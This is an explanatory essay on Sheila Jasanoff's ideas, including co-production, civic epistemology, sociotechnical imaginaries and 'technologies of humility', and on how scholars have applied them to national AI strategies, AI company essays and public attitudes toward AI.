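# Sheila Jasanoff on sociotechnical imaginaries and the democratic governance of AI

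## Who Sheila Jasanoff is and the ideas her work starts from

Sheila Jasanoff (born 1944) is an Indian-American scholar who studies the role of science and technology in the law and politics of democracies. She is Pforzheimer Professor of Science and Technology Studies at Harvard Kennedy School. Most of her research concerns chemicals, genetic engineering, courts and the environment. She has spoken about artificial intelligence mainly in lectures and interviews, but writers on AI governance borrow the concepts she developed in studying those older cases.

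Jasanoff's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a first degree in mathematics from Radcliffe College, a master's in linguistics from Bonn, a Harvard doctorate in linguistics (1973) and a Harvard law degree (1976), followed by two years at an environmental law firm in Boston. She describes what happened next in an interview, Pickersgill and Jasanoff's *ST(&)S* (2018). Her husband's job took the family to Cornell University, in a small town with no environmental law to practise, and she found a half-time research post in Cornell's programme on science, technology and society. Three young researchers there had asked the US National Science Foundation to fund a comparison of chemical regulation in Britain, France and the United States. The foundation liked the idea but wanted a lawyer on the team and Germany in the study. Jasanoff, who had a law degree and knew German, joined the project and has compared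 countries ever since.

Cornell turned the programme into a full department in 1991, with Jasanoff as founding chair. She moved to Harvard in 1998 and founded its Program on Science, Technology and Society. In 2022 she won Norway's Holberg Prize, which honours work in the humanities, social sciences and law. The committee's citation, on the Holberg Prize's page *Sheila Jasanoff*, credits her with much of the vocabulary that scholars now use for the politics of science and technology. Her main books each pursue a fairly definite question:

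- *Controlling Chemicals* (1985, with Brickman and Ilgen): why do Western democracies regulate the same toxic substances differently?
- *The Fifth Branch* (1990): what do scientific advisers to government agencies do when the evidence does not settle the matter?
- *Science at the Bar* (1995): how do American courts and American science change each other?
- *States of Knowledge* (2004, as editor): how do knowledge and political order come into being together?
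- *Designs on Nature* (2005): why did the United States and Europe part ways over biotechnology?
- *Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2015, edited with Sang-Hyun Kim): how do shared visions of the future, which she calls sociotechnical imaginaries, steer technology?
- *The Ethics of Invention* (2016): how can societies govern their inventions responsibly?
- *Can Science Make Sense of Life?* (2019): should biology have the last word on what life means?

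The initials of Jasanoff's field, STS, stand for two strands of scholarship, and she wants the field to include both. "Science, technology and society" developed in the United States out of the anti-war and environmental movements, and its scholars studied how science and technology were affecting the world around them. "Science and technology studies", the more European strand, began with philosophical questions about what knowledge is. Its scholars studied how science itself works, including how researchers settle a controversy and how a measurement made in one laboratory comes to be accepted in another. Together, the two strands form the study of how science, technology and society shape one another.

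### Co-production

In *States of Knowledge*, Jasanoff (2004) defined her central idea, co-production, as the proposition that the ways in which we "know and represent the world" are "inseparable from the ways in which we choose to live in it". Knowledge cannot exist without laboratories, laws, money and trust, and a society needs knowledge to run its affairs and even to describe itself.

In Jasanoff's own, "strong" sense of co-production, people who build a picture of the world as it is are at the same time building a picture of the world as they want it to be. This can happen without anyone cooperating. The word misleads people because many use it for experts and citizens working together to produce something, which Jasanoff called the "weak" sense in Future Earth's interview *‘To be inclusive, you need more voices’* (2014). Nerlich (2015) explained the term to readers who had met only the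 collaborative meaning, using the example of the first hominid to master fire, whose knowledge of how to make fire soon became knowledge of how to wield power.

Jasanoff rejects two simpler alternatives to this view. One is technological determinism, which holds that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. The opposite view is that society alone decides what counts as knowledge, so a scientific finding is a disguised expression of somebody's interests. She writes that science is neither a plain reflection of nature nor a by-product of politics.

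Clark Miller's chapter on climate in *States of Knowledge* shows how science and political institutions can make each other possible, which is a stronger claim than that both play a part. People had once treated climate as a sum of local weather problems. Satellites and computer models of the whole atmosphere let scientists describe it as one global system, which gave governments a reason to create global institutions. Scientists in turn needed institutions with global authority to produce credible knowledge on that scale, so neither the science nor the politics came first. The institutions helped make "the global climate" an object that people could measure, argue over and govern, though this account doesn't imply that the warming itself depends on what institutions say.

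Jasanoff calls co-production an idiom, a way of interpreting events, and denies that it is a theory with laws and predictions. In her words, it "begs for illustration rather than proof". This makes the idea hard to test, since no single case could refute it. It has to be judged by whether it explains particular histories better than its rivals do, and the history she has worked on most is that of biotechnology.

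### Civic epistemology and the regulation of biotechnology

In May 2003 the United States brought a case against the European Union at the World Trade Organization, alleging that its moratorium on genetically modified (GM) food and crops was illegal and unscientific. Both sides had the same technique and the same published science, yet their rules diverged, which one would not expect if technology drove society. Jasanoff (2008), in *Trading Uncertainties*, argued that the rules diverged because governments had disagreed since the 1980s about what they were regulating.

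American agencies focused on regulating products. A 1986 White House policy, the Coordinated Framework, treated genetic modification as an extension of older breeding methods and left new crops and drugs to existing laws. On this view, regulators needed to consider only whether a tomato was harmful, not how it was made, and could leave other decisions to the market. Leading molecular biologists lent the policy their authority by describing gene transfer as precise and predictable.

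British officials thought the process of genetic modification deserved its own scrutiny wherever anyone used it. Ecologists took part in the British discussions and asked what modified plants might do in the fields. The British state also pays, through the National Health Service, when an innovation makes people ill, and Jasanoff thinks this made the state more careful.

Germans worried about a programme, meaning an alliance of science, industry and the state that might abuse its power, as well as about plants and techniques. They remembered such abuses, and their constitution puts human dignity first, so lawmakers tried to decide in advance, by statute, which new things could exist.

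Jasanoff (2005), in *In the democracies of DNA*, followed these habits through several fields of policy. The rules stood as follows when she wrote:

| | United States | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM crops | Existing product laws apply; the country grew about two-thirds of the world's GM crops in 2000 | Case-by-case approval after a national debate; one maize approved, two other crops refused | A 2004 law restricts planting, sets up a register and makes GM growers pay for contaminating other farms |
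| Embryo research | Federal money only for stem-cell lines that existed by August 2001 | Legal under licence until about 14 days | No creating or destroying embryos for research; scientists may import stem cells made before a cut-off date |
| Surrogate motherhood | State courts decide; California's favour the couple who commissioned the child | Legal, but courts will not enforce the agreement | Banned |

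Jasanoff introduced a second concept, civic epistemology, to explain why each public found its own arrangement reasonable. It means a political community's customary way of testing and accepting the knowledge used in public decisions. In *Civic Epistemologies*, she ties it to what publics expect of the state's expertise and reasoning. Americans expect a claim to survive attack by an opponent, as in a courtroom, and they value numbers. The British find a claim more credible when ordinary people can see the proof for themselves and when the person vouching for it has a record of public service. Germans trust an expert committee when it includes every relevant point of view.

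The embryo is the clearest case for thinking that more data would not have brought the three countries together. Britain permits research until the embryo develops the primitive streak, a thickened line of cells that precedes the nervous system and appears at about 14 days. Most biologists held that development has no sharp boundaries, but the committee that drew up the British rule, led by the philosopher Mary Warnock, chose the streak because everyone could observe it and agree on it. Germany's constitutional court put the line at the fusion of egg and sperm. Both countries knew the same embryology, and neither could have learned from another decade of microscopy when a cluster of cells acquires a claim to protection.

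Crops are a harder case, since much of that dispute was about evidence. Suppose every feeding trial found GM maize as safe as ordinary maize. An American regulator would have most of the answer he needed, while a British one would still want to know about weeds and insects, which further trials could address. A German legislator would want to know who pays when pollen drifts into an organic farmer's field, which is not something a trial could settle. It was also no use asking which side had science behind it. *Regulatory diversity*, a review of *Designs on Nature* in Issues in Science and Technology, noted that policymakers in every jurisdiction invoked the authority of science for the course they had chosen.

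The American complaint had some basis, though. In 2006 the trade panel found that Europe had maintained an unlawful moratorium from 1999 to 2003, and that several member states had banned approved products without the risk assessment that the treaty requires. Facts also changed British opinion considerably. In 1996 it emerged that government experts had wrongly predicted that "mad cow" disease would not pass to humans and had hidden their own uncertainty. Public trust in GM food collapsed soon afterwards. Data can therefore shift a country's position, sometimes sharply, but Jasanoff argues that they do so through questions and standards of proof that do not come from the data.

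The argument may also be circular. If the evidence for a nation's civic epistemology is the way it regulates, the civic epistemology can hardly explain the regulation. The comparison partly avoids this problem because similar habits appear in fields as different as maize and surrogacy. It explains American stem-cell policy less well, because the United States held back there despite otherwise welcoming biological novelty. Jasanoff attributes this to President George W. Bush's need to keep religious conservatives in his coalition. She is probably right, but her explanation relies on electoral interest, which suggests that culture only partly explains how a country regulates.

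### The charge that facts become politics

Critics have long argued that this kind of talk reduces facts to politics. The dispute peaked in the "science wars" of the 1990s, when scientists accused STS scholars of treating every finding as just another claim by an interested party. Some STS scholars have since publicly asked whether their field gave useful arguments to people who deny climate change.

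Sudall (2022), in *Constructive Critique*, makes this charge against Jasanoff by name. His essay is a polemic and is sometimes unfair. For example, he reads a passage in which she complains that her colleagues neglect questions of justice as if she endorsed the neglect. But two of his points deserve an answer. He argues that co-production gives too little weight to the physical world, which is also a "producer"; lead damages a child's brain whatever a court concludes from the evidence. He also argues that some human producers have far more influence than others, so if nobody may draw a firm line between science and non-science, the party with the best lawyers will decide where it falls.

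Jasanoff had replied to the general charge five years earlier, in *No funeral bells* (Jasanoff and Simmet 2017). She and Simmet maintain that facts used in policy carry values from the start, because people choose which parts of reality to investigate and design the procedures that certify the results. They do not treat lies as equal to findings. They write of "outright lies", and their standard for public knowledge, which Jasanoff named "serviceable truth" in 1990, includes passing scientific tests. They argue that public facts last because of fairness, transparency, criticism and the chance to appeal. The Bush and Blair governments bypassed those safeguards when they claimed to have evidence of weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and Jasanoff and Simmet trace the disaster to that.

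She returned to the subject in an August 2026 interview with Harvard Magazine, Farrar's *What Makes a Fact, According to a Harvard Social Scientist* (2026). She said people reach different conclusions from the same evidence because observations of anything complex, such as falling birth rates or climate change, rarely point to a single conclusion. Social scientists call this "interpretive flexibility". She compared it to the photograph of a dress that some viewers in 2015 saw as black and blue and others as white and gold. She added that people also disagree over science that affects how they live because experts come from different disciplines, modellers and technicians know different things, and laypeople may have dealt with dishonest or unreliable experts themselves.

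Viewers of the dress disagreed in good faith about its colors, but it was in fact blue and black. The example may be better than she intended, because it shows that several readings of the evidence can be reasonable while one of them is correct, and her position requires no stronger claim. In the same interview she defends scientists' right to judge science. She says the agreement of a close-knit group of specialists may be enough for a new subatomic particle, but people may ask for a larger part when findings bear on everyone's life, as with infectious disease. She worries that open political agendas, rather than criteria vetted by practitioners, are now driving science, a complaint she would have no ground for if she thought facts were merely politics.

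Sudall's point about power is harder to dismiss, and Jasanoff and Simmet's own history supports it. They describe how the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 opened American agencies to public scrutiny and court challenges, which interests of every kind then used for decades to attack the agencies' facts. Openness and appeal are two of the virtues on which Jasanoff and Simmet base public truth, but here they helped to weaken it. Fair procedure can explain why citizens accept a fact, but it cannot guarantee that the fact is true or that everyone can afford to take part.

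Jasanoff's biotechnology comparison led her mainly to a conclusion about democracy. The way a country regulates a technology also settles which questions its citizens get to argue about. In 2005 she judged that the United States, the country most hospitable to innovation, gave its public the least opportunity to debate the aims of innovation. Britain had opened its experts' doubts to debate, but argued more about the facts than about what ought to be done. Germany had held a long public debate about the ethics, then set barriers so high that she thought they left too little room for learning from disorder. She did not offer any of the three as a model, because she doubts that one nation can add another's political forms to its own. But a regulator in any of them could declare a crop or a clinical technique safe without addressing who decides what it is for, a question that comes up with every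 new technology.

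## What a sociotechnical imaginary is, and how the idea has been applied to AI

Governments often decide what a technology is for before anyone has built much of it, and Jasanoff wanted to know where such decisions come from. In *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling proposed studying this through a two-year comparison of the United States, South Korea and Germany, looking for what they called "sociotechnical imaginaries". The noun comes from social and political theory, where writers such as Charles Taylor use "imaginary" for the picture of social life that members of a society share and act on. Jasanoff extended the idea to science and technology, which had little place in Taylor's account.

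### The definitions of 2009 and 2015

*Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009) defined sociotechnical imaginaries as "collectively imagined forms of social life and social order" reflected in the design and completion of "nation-specific" scientific and technological projects. The concept therefore applied only to countries.

In *Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2015), Jasanoff redefined sociotechnical imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". These visions draw on a shared understanding of how people could live together. Advances in science and technology would make this way of living possible, and it would encourage further advances.

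The main change in the 2015 definition is that it no longer limits imaginaries to nations. Bacchi (2022), in *Sociotechnical imaginaries and WPR*, compares it with the 2009 definition and notes that companies, social movements and professional societies can now have imaginaries too. Later writers sometimes conflate the two definitions. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, quotes the 2015 wording but credits it to the 2009 article, whose definition would not have covered the AI companies Barkett writes about.

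The 2015 definition sets four fairly demanding conditions. One person can think of a vision, but Jasanoff counts it as an imaginary only once a community has adopted it. It becomes institutionally stable when laws, agencies and budgets depend on it, so that it can survive a change of minister. People must also perform it publicly, as President Syngman Rhee did in 1956 when he addressed an "Atoms for Peace" exhibition in Seoul. Finally, the future it describes must be desirable to somebody, so an imaginary always includes a judgement about how people ought to live.

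### Nuclear power in the United States and South Korea

South Korea bought reactors from American firms, so South Korea and the United States had much the same technology, but they had very different ideas of what it was for.

In the United States, which had built and used the bomb, the government presented itself as a responsible regulator whose job was to contain a technology that might run out of control. The notes to *Containing the Atom* show how far this idea of containment extended into law. By the early 2000s each reactor site had to carry $300 million of insurance, as part of a $10 billion total for compensation after an accident. In 1999 the Department of Energy began burying military waste in New Mexico, where it had to design permanent markers to stop people in the distant future from digging it up. The courts decided which harms had to be contained, and in 1983 the Supreme Court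 ruled that regulators did not have to weigh the psychological harm to people living nearby when they let a reactor restart at Three Mile Island, the site of a serious accident in 1979.

South Korean leaders wanted "atoms for development". On New Year's Day 1947, before the South Korean state existed, the newspaper Donga-ilbo was running a series called "Scientific Design for Reconstructing the Fatherland". Park Chung Hee, the general who ruled from 1961 to 1979, put the idea in his 1972 constitution, which directed the state to promote science and technology for the sake of the economy. Protecting the public from nuclear accidents was a lower priority. In 1975 the most that victims of an accident could claim was 3 billion won, about $6.2 million. By 2001 the government had raised the limit to 50 billion won, still a tiny fraction of the American limit.

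Jasanoff and Kim argue that these visions led the two states to respond differently to Three Mile Island, the 1986 Chernobyl disaster and anti-nuclear protest. South Korean officials tended to treat opposition as anxiety that they could ease with reassurance or money. When critics questioned the safety of two planned reactors in 1988, the science ministry invited foreign experts to reassure the public. Another ministry set up a foundation in 1992 to calm fears about nuclear sites, and the government later offered $300 million, plus $8.5 million a year, to whichever region would take the country's nuclear waste.

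One episode suggests that some opponents of nuclear power shared the vision that officials promoted. In the 1990s an international consortium planned to give North Korea reactors of a South Korean standard design. Many South Korean activists who opposed nuclear power at home welcomed the plan because they expected it to ease tension and relieve poverty in the North. They too were treating a reactor as a way to develop a poor country, though they may simply have wanted peace more than they disliked reactors.

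### How a vision takes hold

In *Dreamscapes*, Jasanoff describes four phases in the life of an imaginary: origins, embedding, resistance and extension. In the same book, the historian William Storey traces one imaginary to Cecil Rhodes, who envisioned a southern Africa under white British rule, with railways running through it. Rhodes controlled the diamond mines and became prime minister of the Cape Colony in 1890, so he could embed this vision in railways, companies and laws. The Boer republics and African peoples resisted it and fought wars against British expansion.

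Extension means that a vision spreads to new places, where people usually change it. *Shaping the future*, a review by Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne of 306 articles that use the concept, describes a study by Pfotenhauer and Jasanoff of three countries that copied the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's model of innovation. British planners confined the model to Cambridge University and hoped it would restore national leadership. In Portugal it became a nationwide network for catching up with richer countries, and Singapore used it to build global alliances to make up for its small size.

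Most visions never become sociotechnical imaginaries. The sociologist Stephen Hilgartner calls the vision of a small, well-placed group a "vanguard vision", which may grow into an imaginary. Hendriks and colleagues give the example of Sweden's plans to remove carbon dioxide from the air, which had strong backing from technical experts and some policymakers but never caught on with the wider public. Much of the writing on AI imaginaries deals with visions at about this stage.

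### What an imaginary is not

Jasanoff distinguishes imaginaries from several related ideas, including ideology. An ideology is usually a doctrine about who should hold power, and people with opposed ideologies can share an imaginary. For example, the South Korean activists who welcomed reactors for North Korea disliked the generals who had built them in the South.

An imaginary is easier to distinguish from a policy agenda. The Harvard STS Program's *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project* describes imaginaries as less explicit than agendas, less tied to a single issue or goal, and less politically accountable. For example, a minister who promises ten reactors by a certain date has an agenda, and voters can punish her for missing it, but they can't vote out the belief that a modern nation needs reactors.

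Forecasts describe what will happen, whether or not anyone wants it. They can also help bring it about, since a company that predicts a breakthrough may attract the money to achieve it. Hendriks and colleagues illustrate the difference between forecasts and imaginaries with "Industry 4.0", the German programme for digital factories. Industry associations used specific forecasts about efficiency to help firms justify buying equipment. The imaginary was the broader vision of Germany's industrial future that made the purchases seem worthwhile.

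Advertising overlaps with sociotechnical imaginaries, and the Harvard STS Program's *Methodological Pointers* recommends advertising campaigns as evidence of them, particularly for companies and movements that publish few official records. But a campaign shows only what a company wants people to imagine. A researcher needs other evidence to show that people do imagine it, or that an institution has acted on it.

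### Studies of AI imaginaries

Scholars other than Jasanoff carried out the studies of AI below. They mostly analysed texts, which are good evidence that somebody has performed a vision in public, but weaker evidence that a community holds it or that institutions have built on it.

National AI strategies come closest to the nuclear case. In 2022 Bareis and Katzenbach published a study of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. It predates ChatGPT and is now mainly of historical interest. Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), report that Bareis and Katzenbach found all four governments presenting AI as inevitable and disruptive, and its uncertain future as a reason for the state to lead. The governments' visions differed in their cultural, political and economic content. Bareis and Katzenbach also argued that such visions lock countries into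 a course, because investments need to produce returns and people expect governments to keep their promises.

This is evidence of an institutional vision, since governments wrote the documents and could pay for what they described. It doesn't show that French or Chinese citizens shared their government's vision. The claim about lock-in concerns what happened after publication, so confirming it would require looking at budgets and later decisions.

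Oldenburg and Papyshev also describe a study by Bakiner (2023) of 302 responses to the European Union's draft AI Act. The respondents disagreed with one another about what AI is and how far the law should steer it. They also disagreed with lawmakers about what AI's characteristics meant for regulation. The responses show rival visions within a single legislative process, which a set of government strategies cannot show.

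For their own study, Oldenburg and Papyshev read one text from each of three groups. The first was *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI could exterminate humanity. The second was the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which represented accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible. The third was the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harm AI does now. Oldenburg and Papyshev asked what future each text describes, whom that future benefits, how AI fits into the history of technology and how much control people have.

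In Oldenburg and Papyshev's reading, MIRI puts survival first, so it calls for an international effort to halt or strictly control AI development. Andreessen wants abundance through free markets and treats regulators as obstacles. DAIR wants technology that communities help design and can refuse. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that such narratives narrow governments' choices by making AI's course look fixed.

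Their findings only partly support that conclusion. DAIR describes AI as something people can reshape or reject, and MIRI's call for an "off switch" suggests it thinks the technology can be stopped. One manifesto per group is also weak evidence of what the group believes. The study is useful as a description of the rhetoric, and its authors claim only that these narratives could enter policy.

Barkett studied essays by the heads of two companies that are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Sam Altman of OpenAI published *The Intelligence Age*, about a thousand words long, in September 2024. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *Machines of Loving Grace*, about ten times as long, the following month. Barkett found the same four moves in both. Each man says he is not a prophet but still prophesies. Each also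 presents AGI as the next step in history, admits real risks within a hopeful story, and makes companies like his own seem indispensable without dwelling on their commercial interests.

Barkett argues that rivals have reason to sound different, so the resemblance must come partly from the position their companies occupy. This is plausible, but the companies also faced the same investors and regulators at the same time, and Barkett concedes that shared market pressure or imitation may explain some of it. A sceptic could say that the essays simply serve the companies' commercial interests. Barkett replies that by writing them, the two men help create the role of steward of humanity's future, and with it the interests the sceptic takes for granted, but two essays are too little evidence to settle the disagreement.

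Barkett also did not study how readers responded, so on this evidence the essays are vanguard visions rather than sociotechnical imaginaries. His political point still holds. Voters can remove a government whose vision they dislike, but they have no such power over a company. Both essays present people in poor countries as beneficiaries of AGI, but those people had no part in writing either one.

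### Whose vision is it?

Bacchi objects mainly to the word "collectively". Jasanoff traces imaginaries to the political cultures of nations, and she and Kim have written of "the American sociotechnical imagination". Bacchi points out that the idea of a single American political culture became popular in the 1920s, when strikes and riots made the country look divided. She fears that speaking of a nation's imaginary may hide the people who reject it.

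The South Korean case partly supports her objection. *Containing the Atom* draws heavily on presidents, ministries and national newspapers. Between 2003 and 2005, the rural town of Buan fought a plan to build a nuclear waste repository there. *A Site of Bounded Imaginaries* compares the accounts of nuclear experts, environmental activists and local residents, and finds that the residents' visions of the future remained marginal in policy. If the collective is South Korea, it includes the people of Buan, who did not want what the national vision offered them.

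Jasanoff has a partial reply, since *Dreamscapes* allows several imaginaries to exist in one society, in tension or in what she and Kim call a "productive dialectical relationship". Resistance is one of the book's four phases, and Kim's chapter covers the South Korean movements that contested the official vision. The Harvard STS Program adds that members of the public form their own imaginaries of the people in power and judge them accordingly.

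This handles rivalry between visions better than disagreement within one. Kiesewetter, Rahm and Tangnäs, who answered Bacchi on the same page, suggest reading "collectively imagined" as "often represented as" collective. That seems right, and it makes the claim more modest. A researcher who has read only government strategies can call a vision official, and perhaps dominant, but needs evidence from other people before calling it shared.

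### Does it explain anything?

The concept of imaginaries faces the same charge of circularity as civic epistemology, because South Korea's reactors cannot be both the evidence for its vision and what the vision explains. Jasanoff and Kim cautiously call imaginaries "powerful cultural resources" that never strictly determine policy. In its advice on method, the Harvard programme says that comparison of this kind need not aim at general causal laws. Yet it also says that imaginaries help explain why some visions win support over others, which is a causal claim.

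Carrigan (2021), in *The voyages of concepts*, thinks part of the trouble with the concept comes from Jasanoff's deliberate effort to overcome divisions such as the one between ideas and material things. Carrigan would keep these divisions as tools for thinking, because without them it is hard to see variation within the thing being studied. The 2015 definition makes institutional support part of what an imaginary is, so anyone who wants to know whether a vision produced an institution, or the institution produced the vision, has to separate the two again.

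In the nuclear case, the evidence for the vision does not depend on the policy, because the newspaper series of 1947 came before any Korean reactor. South Korea has almost no oil or gas, but scarcity can't fully explain its nuclear policy, since Italy also imports most of its fuel and closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987. This doesn't prove that the imaginary explains the rest.

AI researchers have had less time to gather such evidence. Hendriks and colleagues found that most studies of imaginaries used material from the 2000s and especially the 2010s, and that fewer than ten examined historical imaginaries. This focus on recent material is odd because the concept requires visions to last. A manifesto from 2023 has also had little time to meet that requirement.

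### Can surveys measure it?

A survey seems the natural way to find out whether people share a vision. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed how 40,960 people in 24 countries answered a question about whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Optimism about science and technology in general was the strongest predictor of a favourable answer across the whole sample and among the leading predictors in every country. They then sorted people into eleven groups by their values, excluding their views on AI. The share who favoured AI ranged only from 49.1% to 62.2% across the groups, and most of the disagreement was within groups rather than between them.

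Flanders and Nungsari acknowledge that one broad question cannot recover a complete imaginary. Two people may both call AI good for humanity when one hopes for cures and the other for a stronger army. Nor can an opinion poll show that a ministry has built a programme around either hope. But a survey can test whether a vision is held "collectively", which studies of texts mostly assume. If a government claimed to speak for a nation united behind AI and half the nation thought AI was bad for humanity, the vision would not be collectively held, though it might still be official.

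### Hope and dread

Much of the debate about AI is about disaster, but Jasanoff's 2015 definition mentions only desirable futures. According to Futures Garden's *Sociotechnical Imaginaries from Jasanoff*, a chapter of a master's thesis, this is because she thinks that efforts to develop new technology begin from "positive visions of social progress", and that fears accompany them.

*Dreamscapes* also covers futures that societies want to avoid, although its definition mentions only desirable ones. CASTAC (2024), in an article on Dutch flood defences, quotes a later passage in which Jasanoff adds "or of resistance against the undesirable". Walton (2022) excerpts the book's last chapter at length in *Science Fiction, Technology, Technoscience, Innovation*. In that chapter, Jasanoff treats both utopian and dystopian science fiction as a store of imaginaries, and she writes that such stories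 show which harms a society is most desperate to avoid. Ulrike Felt's chapter describes how Austria made refusing nuclear power, and later genetically modified crops, part of its national identity.

The American half of the original case also began with fear. In a note to *Containing the Atom*, Jasanoff and Kim dispute an earlier finding that the mushroom cloud seldom appeared in media coverage of nuclear power. They argue that the image was everywhere in popular culture, and that people can connect a power station with a bomb without seeing the image. Americans were supposed to want a future in which the government contained that danger.

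Dread can belong to an imaginary when people attach it to an order they would prefer. MIRI's text meets that test because MIRI wants an international regime that could stop dangerous AI. But if hopes and fears both qualify, the word "desirable" excludes very little, and whether a vision counts as an imaginary depends mostly on the other three conditions. MIRI's warning would become a sociotechnical imaginary once a wider public took it up and governments built treaties or agencies on it.

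## Her case against leaving technology to experts in risk

Citizens mostly don't argue about their society's choices of technology as they argue about laws, even if societies make those choices through shared visions. In *The Ethics of Invention*, Jasanoff (2016) tries to explain why, and argues that the usual reasons for leaving technology to specialists are bad.

### Three mistaken beliefs

Her first premise is that technology governs people much as law does, because it affects who benefits, who bears the burdens and who has power over whom. Her second is that people in a democracy are entitled to a say in what governs them. In *Technological Innovation Doesn’t Have to Make Us Less Human*, a Mother Jones interview about the book, she compared putting a technology in place to putting a political leader in place.

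Three common beliefs stop people from drawing the obvious conclusion. Goñi (2019), in *Socio-epistemological challenges of democratic innovation*, a review of the book, quotes her definitions of them:

- Technological determinism, which her idea of co-production also rejects, gives every invention an unstoppable momentum.
- Technocracy is the belief that people do control technology, but only specialists are fit to do it.
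- The language of "unintended consequences" implies that nobody can or need think ahead about what will go wrong.

Jasanoff thinks the first two beliefs work together, though they seem to contradict each other. If technology's course is fixed, the only task left is to keep the machines running safely, and engineers know more about that than voters do. When the engineers fail, people can use the third belief to excuse them.

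Jasanoff again answers determinism by pointing out that countries do different things with the same technology. Her Holberg Lecture, *Democracy in an Unknowable World* (Jasanoff, 2022), adds that Germany decided to phase out nuclear power and the United States went decades with almost no new plants. Against technocracy, she argues that people who work with a technology often know things its designers don't. The operator of a grain elevator knows how seed is actually stored and shipped, but he doesn't publish in scientific journals, so risk assessors rarely hear from him. After the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, the authorities closed clinics that were treating victims with thiosulfate. Jasanoff says the doctors had little firm evidence for overruling what the victims reported.

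Her case against the third belief is less complete. Chernobyl supports it well, since insiders knew about the flaws in the reactor's design and kept them from the public. But some harms are unforeseeable. When chemists introduced CFCs as refrigerants around 1930, nobody knew enough about the upper atmosphere to predict damage to the ozone layer. Jasanoff can still fairly say that somebody should have the job of watching for such harms, and she observes that often nobody has overall responsibility.

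### Value judgements in expert advice

Jasanoff also disputes the technocratic view that estimating a danger is a purely factual job. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), she studied the scientific committees that advise American regulators. According to her summary in *Technologies of Humility* (2003), agencies called the committees' work "peer review", but unlike a journal's reviewers, the committees also had to endorse the agency's reading of the evidence and define things that no scientist had previously needed to define, such as a "fine" particle or the "maximally-exposed person".

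One of her examples is the maximum tolerated dose, roughly the most that laboratory animals can take over a long test without being poisoned outright. A high dose makes it easier to detect a weak carcinogen in a small group of animals, but it can also make a substance look dangerous when it is harmless in the amounts people encounter. Toxicologists can describe this trade-off, but they can't determine scientifically whether it is worse to miss a carcinogen or to ban a useful chemical. The committee's choice then appears in its report as a technical figure, and few outsiders recognize it as a choice.

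The committee's choice of dose undermines the claim that experts should decide because they only report facts. Its findings still aren't arbitrary, since the tumours in the animals are real whichever dose it picks. Jasanoff concluded that a committee's credibility depends less on how other scientists rate its science than on its honesty, its openness, how well it represents different views, and whether courts and the public can hold it to account.

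### What a probability leaves out

Formal risk assessment estimates how likely and how severe specified harms are. Jasanoff groups it with cost-benefit analysis and climate modelling as "technologies of hubris", and finds three faults in them. Analysts focus on well-defined, short-term dangers, and their skill makes the analysis look complete. They exclude people who can't state objections in technical terms. They seldom revise their starting assumptions, even after a disaster. After the Bhopal gas leak, for example, the chemical industry improved its accounting and its communication about risk, but nobody developed a method for assessing what happens when a factory designed in one industrial culture operates in another.

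If an agency estimates that a pesticide will cause one extra cancer for every million people exposed, and that 50 million people will be exposed, it should expect 50 extra cancers. Jasanoff proposes "technologies of humility" to complement such methods of predicting risk. They start from the limits of prediction and address framing, vulnerability, distribution and learning.

*Framing* is how people define the problem and the technology's purpose. The estimate of the pesticide's risk covers only one chemical, but farm workers may breathe in several. The experts also assumed that farms need the pesticide, so nobody has compared using it with growing a different crop.

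*Vulnerability* concerns who will be hurt and why. Risk assessors already sort people by age or genetic predisposition, but Jasanoff thinks they neglect history, place and social ties. A worker with a clinic nearby and relatives to look after him is safer than one who has just arrived and knows nobody, even if both inhale the same amount of a pollutant.

*Distribution* concerns who benefits and who is harmed. A total of fifty cancers doesn't show whether they are spread across a country or concentrated in the towns around a factory. In the late 1990s a small activist organisation, RAFI, campaigned against a technique for making crops produce sterile seed, which would have stopped farmers from saving seed to replant. Monsanto, which was reportedly about to buy the company with the patent, backed down. Jasanoff treats the campaign as a popular assessment of a technology that official bodies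 had failed to assess.

*Learning* concerns how people will find out if the estimate was wrong, and how they will explain the error. If 200 cancers appear, the manufacturer may blame careless spraying and the workers may blame the pesticide. Jasanoff wants societies to weigh such rival explanations in public instead of looking for a single cause.

Risk assessors can take some of these criticisms into account. A 1996 American law already required regulators to consider the combined effect of pesticides that act on the body in the same way, and an economist can calculate how harms fall on rich and poor. Framing is harder to take into account because it determines what the assessors calculate. Jasanoff doesn't say how to weigh the four points against each other, for instance when a technology is very useful but its harms fall unfairly. She calls them "pebbles thrown into a pond" and concedes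 that they may not be enough to change institutions.

### The dispute over genetically modified crops

The United States, Canada and Argentina brought a trade case against Europe's moratorium on GM crops, which gave Jasanoff a chance to put these ideas to a tribunal. Howse explains in *Democracy, Science, and Free Trade* that the World Trade Organization's food-safety agreement allows a country to set stricter rules than the international standard only if it bases them on risk assessment and scientific evidence. Howse thinks this can improve democratic debate, since a government has to give reasons beyond public alarm.

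Jasanoff and four other scholars sent the tribunal a brief as "friends of the court", outsiders who offer expertise in a case. In *Amicus Curiae Brief* (Busch, Grove-White and colleagues, 2004), they objected that the complaining countries treated risk assessment as purely factual, with values entering only when governments decide what to do about the risk. They argued that values enter much earlier, because an assessor has to choose whether to count deaths or illnesses, and whether to assume that farmers follow best practice or behave as they typically do.

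Busch and colleagues sorted disputes by how certain the science was and how much people agreed about methods and values. They judged both to be high in an earlier case about asbestos and low for GM crops. They therefore asked the tribunal to accept Europe's delay as reasonable, and to review how governments had reached their decisions without ruling on whether the science was right.

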